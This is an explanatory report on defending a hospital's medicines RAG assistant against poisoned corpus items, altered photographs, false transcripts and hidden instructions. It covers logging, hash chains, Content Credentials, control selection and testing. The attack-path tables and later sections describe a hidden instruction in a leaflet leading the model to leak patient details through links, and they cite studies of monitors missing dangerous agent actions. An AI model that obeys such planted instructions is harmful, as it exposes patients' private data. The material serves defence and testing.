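| Versions | The model, its settings, the embedding model and the index | To repeat the conditions |
| Final input | Everything the model received, including pictures at the size it read | To find hidden instructions |
| Answer | The text as displayed | To see what the reader saw |
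| Citations | Each page, image region or timestamp | To see what the reader could check |

Staff can't reliably reconstruct this record later by asking a model which sentences it used. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested whether the sentences that language models cited as support were enough to produce the same answer again, and about half the time they weren't. Even with the log, the hospital can't repeat a run if the provider withdraws that version of the model, though it can still read the old input and answer.

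The hospital keeps a separate record of each file's entry into the corpus. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compares corpus poisoning to an attack on a software supply chain, in which a harmful component arrives through a trusted supplier. So the hospital records which account uploaded the photograph, its hash on arrival, the checks it passed and who approved it. If the supplier says it sent a correct picture, the hospital can check the supplier's copy against the recorded hash.

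### Hash chaining

An employee who approved the false photograph might want to edit the log. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is record number n, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 40, its hash and every later hash change, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches from record 40 onwards.

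The employee could still recalculate all the later hashes and replace the whole chain. To prevent this, the hospital sends the latest hash every hour to an outside organisation that the employee can't influence. The employee can then change only the records made since the last hash went out.

The chain proves that the records existed in this form and order when the hash left the hospital, but not that they were accurate or complete when the software wrote them.

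Raucle (2026), a company selling such a system, extends the idea from a single chain to a network. Each step, such as a retrieval or a call to a model, gets a signed receipt that refers to the receipts for the steps before it. An investigator can trace an answer back through the receipts to the user's question. The receipts contain hashes instead of text, which provides some privacy. But hashing doesn't keep a short question secret, because someone who suspects that a doctor asked about a particular patient can hash likely wordings and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each question before hashing it prevents this.

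### Content Credentials

Hashes in the hospital's log don't show what happened to the photograph before it arrived. Content Credentials can provide some of that history. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches the file's hash and a statement about how someone made or changed the picture, recording or video, and signs both. The hospital's software then checks the signature and recalculates the hash.

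| Result of the check | What the hospital learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from the supplier | The holder of the supplier's signing key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the label shows the right strength |
| Valid signature from an unknown signer | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it | Whether to trust that person |
| The file doesn't match its record | Something changed after the signing | Whether an attacker or an ordinary resizing program changed it |
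| No credentials | Nothing | Whether the file ever had any |

A supplier, or anyone who steals the signing key, can alter a photograph and then sign it. A camera that works correctly will also sign a genuine photograph of a forged box. The signature still has some value after an incident, because a supplier that signed a false photograph can't easily deny having supplied it.

Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot leaves them out, and many websites and programs strip them when they process a file. The hospital would do better to require signatures only from suppliers that have agreed to provide them, and to treat a missing signature from those suppliers as a reason for review. Rejecting every unsigned photograph would exclude most genuine ones from suppliers that don't use the standard.

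### Proof-carrying answers

The system can also attach evidence to the answer itself. As *PAGR* (2026) explains, the idea is related to proof-carrying code, in which a computer accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI answers. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can check, and an answer y to the signed input x complies if

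φ(x, y) = 1

For the medicines assistant, the rule might require every dose in an answer to appear, for the same drug, in a leaflet that a hospital pharmacist has signed. Software would check the proof that the answer meets this rule before displaying it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a version for numbers, which count as verified only if they match a claim from an authoritative source.

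This rule would stop the model from inventing or miscopying a dose. Like any check of an answer against its source, it wouldn't catch a false source that a pharmacist had approved by mistake. The rule could also omit something important, such as the patient's age, and so allow an adult dose from a signed leaflet when the patient is a child.

*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a design for regulated work. The system checks each answer against legal and internal policies, fixes the cited sources with cryptographic records and gives auditors a receipt they can verify themselves. The paper specifies the design for later testing and offers no evidence yet about how such receipts would perform in a hospital.

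### How much to log

A full log contains copies of the most sensitive material in the system. Questions may name patients, and when the medicines-safety team uses the assistant, the final input may contain whole incident reports. Someone who broke into the log could read in one place material that the permission checks keep separate. The log must also stay out of the corpus, or the assistant could retrieve one user's question while answering another's.

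Logging less has a cost as well. If the hospital deleted everything after six months and discovered a false photograph in the seventh, it couldn't find the earliest people affected. It therefore keeps two records for different periods:

- A short record, with the time, account code, item hashes and versions, for three years.
- The full text and pictures for six months, encrypted, with two people needed to open them and a note of every access.

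The short record is enough to find out who received a bad item, but after six months the team can no longer see what the answer said. The record is still personal data because it shows which employee looked up which drug. If an investigation starts, the team extends the six-month limit for the affected answers only.

The hospital can delete the full text without breaking the hash chain. The chain covers the short record and a hash of the full text combined with a secret random value. When the six months end, the hospital deletes both the text and the random value, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

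### Guidance and legal duties

The current general guide to incident response is SP 800-61 revision 3, which the US standards agency NIST published in April 2025. It replaces the four-phase cycle of the 2012 edition with recommendations under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Most of the hospital's nine steps fall under the last two, but logging has to be in place before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published an AI Incident Response Framework in 2025 that adapts this kind of guidance to AI systems and covers attacks through poisoned data and hidden instructions. The hospital still has to add its own procedure for recalling clinical advice.

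The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. An organisation that uses another company's system must tell the provider of such an incident immediately. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A hospital that built its own assistant would count as the provider, so it should agree with the regulator in advance how it may quarantine an item in an emergency.

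The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should follow the same dates.

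Whether the medicines assistant is high-risk depends mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. A tool that only finds passages in leaflets may not count as one, but a tool that calculates a dose for a particular patient probably would. For medical devices, the Act leaves most reports of physical harm to the device rules, which already apply. The hospital should therefore get a legal opinion on the assistant's status now rather than wait for 2028.

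## Choosing controls for each attack path

The hospital now knows which attack paths could do the most harm, but it can't afford every control that might reduce that harm. It chooses controls using a written rule, agreed on before anyone proposes a product.

### The selection rule

The rule needs a measure of the harm that remains once the controls are in place. For an attack that plants an item, the hospital estimates

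residual risk = chance the item enters × harmful acts a month × months until discovery

This gives the expected number of harmful acts per attempted attack, so the hospital doesn't have to guess how often suppliers or thieves will try. Prevention lowers the first two factors, and detection lowers the third. Response lowers the number of harmful acts by reaching readers before they act on a false answer, which requires evidence to find those readers. Paths I and J don't require a planted item, so the hospital counts harmful acts per month for those paths.

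The rule has five steps:

1. Set a limit on residual risk for each severity level. The hospital's invented limits are 0.5 harmful acts at level 5, 2 at level 4, 10 at level 3 and 50 at level 2, with no limit at level 1.
2. Give every path at levels 4 and 5 at least one prevention, one detection, one response and one evidence control.
3. Where several controls would work, prefer one that cuts several paths.
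4. Recalculate each path. If it is still over its limit, add the cheapest control that brings it under.
5. If no control does so, remove the source, medium or feature that the path depends on.

Senior clinicians should set the limits, because each limit is a decision about how much harm to patients the hospital will accept. A limit of 0.5 doesn't mean one death for every two attempts, since not every harmful act injures someone.

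Without step 2, the hospital would probably choose mostly preventive controls. Of the 72 mitigations in Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue, 43 prevent attacks, 20 detect them and only nine react to them.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, compared sets of controls for a hospital assistant that an attacker could reach in five ways, such as by stealing a clinician's login. They scored how easy the attack was, and the score started at 3.89. Blocking one way in helped little, because an attacker would use the easiest one left. Strengthening all five lowered the score to 1.62, and guarding only the model's input lowered it to 2.22. Adding human approval, the most expensive control, brought it no lower than 1.62.

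That last result comes partly from their method, which scores a path by its hardest stage, so a control at any other stage doesn't raise the score. A real attacker would have to get past both controls. They also leave detection and logging out of the score because neither makes an individual attack harder. The hospital's formula does count detection, because it includes the months until discovery.

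Step 4 looks at each path separately because an average can hide a path that nobody has protected. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the risk left by a set of controls is the probability of the likeliest remaining attack path:

R = max Pr(p), over all remaining paths p

The formula treats all outcomes as equally bad, so the hospital compares each path with the limit for its own severity level instead.

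To find the cheapest control, Nagaraja and Bahsi use four cost levels that cover engineering, equipment, daily operation and disruption to users. These levels are ordinal too, so the hospital estimates staff hours where it can. It also counts delay and lost answers, which product descriptions often omit. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences gave no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use. They rebuilt several text filters and measured them on an ordinary desktop processor.

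| Filter | Clean passages removed | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.3% | 0.50 seconds |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 9.8% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| Contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG | 42.0% | 7.26 seconds |

The perplexity filter removed almost no clean passages, but on one set of questions it also missed every planted one. The 42% for the contradiction check can be consistent with the tiny loss of accuracy that Shen and colleagues reported for ReliabilityRAG, because removing a clean passage does no harm if another gives the same answer. But a nurse's question about crushing a tablet may have only one good passage, so the hospital has to measure lost answers on its own questions.

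### The controls for paths A to J

Each row gives one control of each kind, and most paths need others as well.

| Path | Prevention | Detection | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** False text page | Only leaflets that a pharmacist has approved may support a dose or a way of giving a drug | Nightly test questions about high-risk drugs | Quarantine the page and warn everyone who received its advice | The version and rank of each retrieved item |
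| **B.** Altered photograph | A pharmacist compares the photograph with a real package | A vision model reads the strength, and software compares it with the regulator's record | Quarantine all copies and recall the tablets | The uploader's account and the file's hash on arrival |
| **C.** False caption or metadata | The hospital's own model writes new captions | Software asks a vision model which drug the picture shows | Rewrite the caption and any summary that used it | The supplied caption and the one in use |
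| **D.** One image that matches most questions | Each company may supply only one retrieved item, apart from approved leaflets | A scan for hubs, subject by subject | Remove the image and check the answers that used it | A list of the questions that retrieved it |
| **E.** Altered image in a question | Photograph questions stay switched off | An alert if the application receives an image | Switch the function off again | A record of who changed the setting |
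| **F.** Hidden instruction | The application removes addresses the model writes and loads only pictures on the hospital's server | An alert for every address it removes | Quarantine the item and tell the privacy officer | The model's full input and the removed addresses |
| **G.** Recording with a false transcript | A pharmacist listens to every dose before approval | Software compares transcripts from two different recognisers | Withdraw the transcript and warn its readers | The original sound and both transcripts |
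| **H.** Misleading video | The system transcribes the soundtrack and ignores the subtitle file | Software compares subtitles, speech and numbers on screen | Withdraw the video and check infusions in progress | The frames and words the model received |
| **I.** Repeated questions | Incident reports stay in a separate index for the safety team | An alert for many questions about one ward or event | Suspend the account and tell the people affected | The questions and the account's permissions |
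| **J.** Citation with false authority | The assistant shows a dose only if the cited leaflet contains it | Pharmacists check a weekly sample of claims | Correct the answer and contact the reader | The exact page, region or timestamp shown |

The hospital pays first for three controls that each apply to many attack paths. It can use the record behind each answer to investigate all ten paths. One quarantine procedure covers the seven paths that begin in the corpus, and pharmacists' review applies to paths A, B, C, F, G and H.

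Covert advertising is one of the risks for which Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue lists no mitigation, so the hospital goes straight to step 5. It doesn't let the system use manufacturers' pages to support any comparison between drugs.

### When two controls miss the same item

Suppose a pharmacist and a piece of software each miss 20% of false items. If their misses are independent, the software also misses 20% of the items that the pharmacist missed:

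0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

If the same items fool both, the software misses everything the pharmacist missed:

0.2 × 1 = 0.2, or 20%

In that case the second control adds nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that, for any number of layers, miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of controls that judge whether an AI agent's proposed action is dangerous. Two language models each missed about one dangerous action in ten. If their misses were independent, together they would have missed about one in 100, but they missed about one in 20. A fixed list of rules paired with one of the models came close to the miss rate expected from independent controls. Yang also improved the rules until they missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions on their own. This added no protection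 beyond three of the models, because they already caught all the actions that the improved rules newly caught.

The experiment doesn't show why the models failed on the same cases. They might share a blind spot, or the cases might be hard. On another collection, every control missed most of the dangerous actions, and even the rules and the models missed many of the same ones. The test used agents' commands and had no attacker who adapted to the controls, so its figures don't apply to photographs or leaflets. The results still give the hospital a reason to combine different kinds of control and then count the items that all of them miss.

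### Three rows in detail

All the figures in this table are invented. Residual risk is the number of harmful acts per attempt, and in path F a harmful act is a disclosure.

| | **B.** Altered photograph | **F.** Hidden instruction | **G.** Misleading recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Four hours of a pharmacist's time a month | Two weeks of programming, then storage | Three hours of a pharmacist's time a month |
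| Delay | Up to two working days before a photograph can support an answer | None that readers would notice | One working day before a briefing can support an answer |
| Useful answers lost | About three a month | None, but readers lose links to pages outside the index | About ten a month |
| Residual risk, before → after | 28 → 1.5 | 20 → 0.2 | 6 → 0.06 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the model receives an **altered package photograph** for 40 questions a month, the photograph changes 70% of the answers, and readers act on 25% of the changed answers. That makes seven harmful acts a month, or 28 if nobody notices for four months. A pharmacist who catches nine in ten altered photographs reduces this to an expected 2.8 harmful acts per attempt, which is still over the limit.

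The hospital then adds a weekly check in which a vision model reads the strength on each box. If it finds half of the photographs that the pharmacist missed, those cause 1.75 acts each instead of 28:

0.05 × 1.75 + 0.05 × 28 = 1.5

If the vision model misses the same photographs as the pharmacist, the risk stays at 2.8.

There are few ready-made alternatives. *DSPrompt* (2026) describes defences at the retrieval stage of image systems as extremely limited and notes that most check whether a picture agrees with its text. That check wouldn't expose a supplier who falsified both. The paper also mentions IRAG, a newer defence, but it needs several redundant references for each question, and the hospital may have only one photograph of a new package.

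The pharmacist should take the comparison box from the hospital's own shelves, because a dishonest supplier could send a forged one. Photographs from manufacturers' websites don't go through this comparison, so the hospital extends its source tiers to prevent these photographs from supporting an answer about strength. The hospital still can't rule out a small alteration that both the pharmacist and the vision model overlook.

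**Hidden instruction with an outbound link.** Suppose an instruction hidden in a popular leaflet would make the model disclose patients' details in 20 answers before anyone noticed. The application is designed to remove every web address the model writes. If a programming error let one address in 100 through, each attempt would still cause an average of 0.2 disclosures.

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate markers around untrusted text at cost level 1, filters at levels 2 to 3 and human approval at level 4. Markers cost less than the hospital's programming work, but they depend on the model treating the marked text as untrusted. Human approval would make a nurse wait for a second person to approve each answer before she could read it. Removing addresses works even when the model follows an instruction in the untrusted text.

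The path is already far below its limit, but step 2 still requires the other three kinds of control. The alert is especially useful here because a removed address may be the first sign that a leaflet contains an instruction. The instruction can still change the advice in an answer, a harm the hospital counts under path A. It could also lead a nurse to type a patient's name into an outside website herself, which no change to the display would prevent.

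**Misleading recording.** Suppose the assistant uses a guest's briefing for ten questions a month, the false transcript changes half of the answers, and doctors act on a fifth of those. That is one harmful act a month, or six if nobody notices for six months. A pharmacist listens to every dose in the recording, and software compares two transcripts. If each check independently misses 20% of false doses, the residual risk is 6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 harmful acts, under the limit. If both checks miss the same doses, it is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, well over the limit.

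Both recognisers and the pharmacist could easily miss the same error. If noise covers one word, the recognisers might transcribe the guest's "fifteen" as "fifty", and the pharmacist might hear "fifty" too. A second listener would need another three hours a month and might also mishear it.

The hospital can't show that the checks fail independently, so it applies step 5. Its source tiers had allowed an approved briefing to support any answer. Now a recording can support a dose only if an approved leaflet gives the same one. A false dose can then get through only if the software fails to recognise that a question is about doses. If that happens one time in 20, the worst case falls to 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06.

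The drawback is that about ten questions a month go unanswered because only a briefing mentions the dose. Neither the new rule nor the comparison of doses would reveal a spoken warning that the search missed because it was poorly transcribed.

### Testing the choice

Before a test, the hospital sets the attacker's access and budget. For path B, the tester gets one supplier account, 100 uploads and 200 questions through a staff login. Without such limits, a control may fail only because it was tested against a stronger attacker than anyone expects, or pass only because the attacker was very weak.

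The tester should know how every control works and lack only secrets such as passwords. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not assume that their attacker knew which defence was in use, so an informed attacker might do better than their figures suggest. Many published defences have been weaker against informed attackers. Xu and colleagues found that few researchers test against such attackers.

Rewording an attack tests a defence less severely than removing a feature that gives the attack away. Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on planted passages that GPT-4 had paraphrased and people had rewritten, and reported that it still worked well. But when Kumar and Sahaym removed one telltale feature from a standard set of planted passages, the share that their version of RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%, so part of its earlier success had come from how the attack was built.

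The hospital tests each control alone and then all of them together, using the same questions in four conditions, as *Prevented is Not Protected* proposes.

| | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean corpus** | Ordinary errors | Useful answers lost and new errors |
| **Corpus with planted items** | Harm without protection | Harm that remains |

A tester who asks the same questions with and without a control can subtract the bad answers it introduces from those it prevents. In one test of 100 questions with a single planted passage, TrustRAG prevented 20 answers containing the attacker's claim and introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. The researchers read all 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the prevented ones as real improvements, but only six of the introduced ones as real failures. The other 14 mentioned the claim but doubted or rejected it. A pharmacist should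 therefore read the answers that change instead of relying on a search for the false dose.

A detector's success can also depend on how many passages the attacker plants. One detector in the same study stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five. The hospital should repeat its tests with different numbers of planted items.

Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as stopping an attack. Yang's controls could refer a doubtful action to a person, and counting those referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. In the hospital, a flagged photograph counts as stopped only if the system keeps it out of answers until a pharmacist has looked at it.

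### A card for each result

Xu and colleagues propose a short card to accompany every result. Here is one for the test of path B, with invented results.

| Entry | Test of the altered photograph |
|---|---|
| Surface, layer, objective and target | Corpus; checks on the corpus; changing answers; known questions |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Knows both checks; has one supplier account and one staff login |
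| Budget | 100 altered photographs and 200 questions |
| System tested | The versions of the models, index and settings in use that day |
| Assumptions | The pharmacist has a real package for every photograph |
| Informed attacker? | Yes |
| Usefulness | 3 of 500 ordinary questions lost their answer |
| Delay | Two working days for a new photograph |
| Uncertainty | 5 of 100 photographs passed both checks; 95% interval 2% to 11% |

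The last entry changes the decision. Under the earlier assumptions, path B exceeds its limit if more than about 7% of altered photographs pass both checks. The test result was 5%, but the interval extends to 11%. If the pass rate stayed at 5%, the hospital would need to test about 700 photographs to bring the whole interval below 7%. Until then, it should treat path B as unresolved.

For path I, the card should give the amount of private material recovered and the number of questions it took.

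### When to reopen the model

| Event | Example | What the hospital checks again |
|---|---|---|
| New source | Another hospital shares its briefings | Who can write to it, and its tier |
| New medium | Staff can attach photographs | Path E, and whether the other controls can read pictures in questions |
| New tool | The assistant can send messages | Every path that could now cause an action or send data out |
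| New model | The provider replaces the generator | Detector thresholds and the combined tests |
| Incident | A false photograph gets through | Why each control missed it, and how long discovery really took |

A provider can change a model without announcing it. In Yang's experiment, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a different version from the one requested. For 36 of those batches, the only trace of the change was the version name recorded with each call. The hospital already stores the model's version with every answer, so software can raise an alert when the version changes.

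### The objection of false precision

A residual risk of 1.5 can look like a measurement even though it comes from several guesses. Published scores can have the same problem. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's model, changing the difficulty of one step from "low" to "high" lowers the score from 3.89 to 2.22. The score has two decimal places, but nobody measured how many attacks the extra guard would stop.

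The usual reply is that writing down the numbers lets other people challenge the assumptions behind them. If the pharmacist thinks readers act on half of the wrong answers about package strength instead of a quarter, she can double the result to 3.0 and show that path B is over its limit. She couldn't do this if the table said only "medium risk".

The reply is convincing only if people challenge the numbers, and a busy committee may check only whether each figure is under its limit. The hospital therefore prints a range beside each estimate and names the person responsible for each input. If a plausible value would put a path over its limit, the committee has to discuss that path before approving the table.
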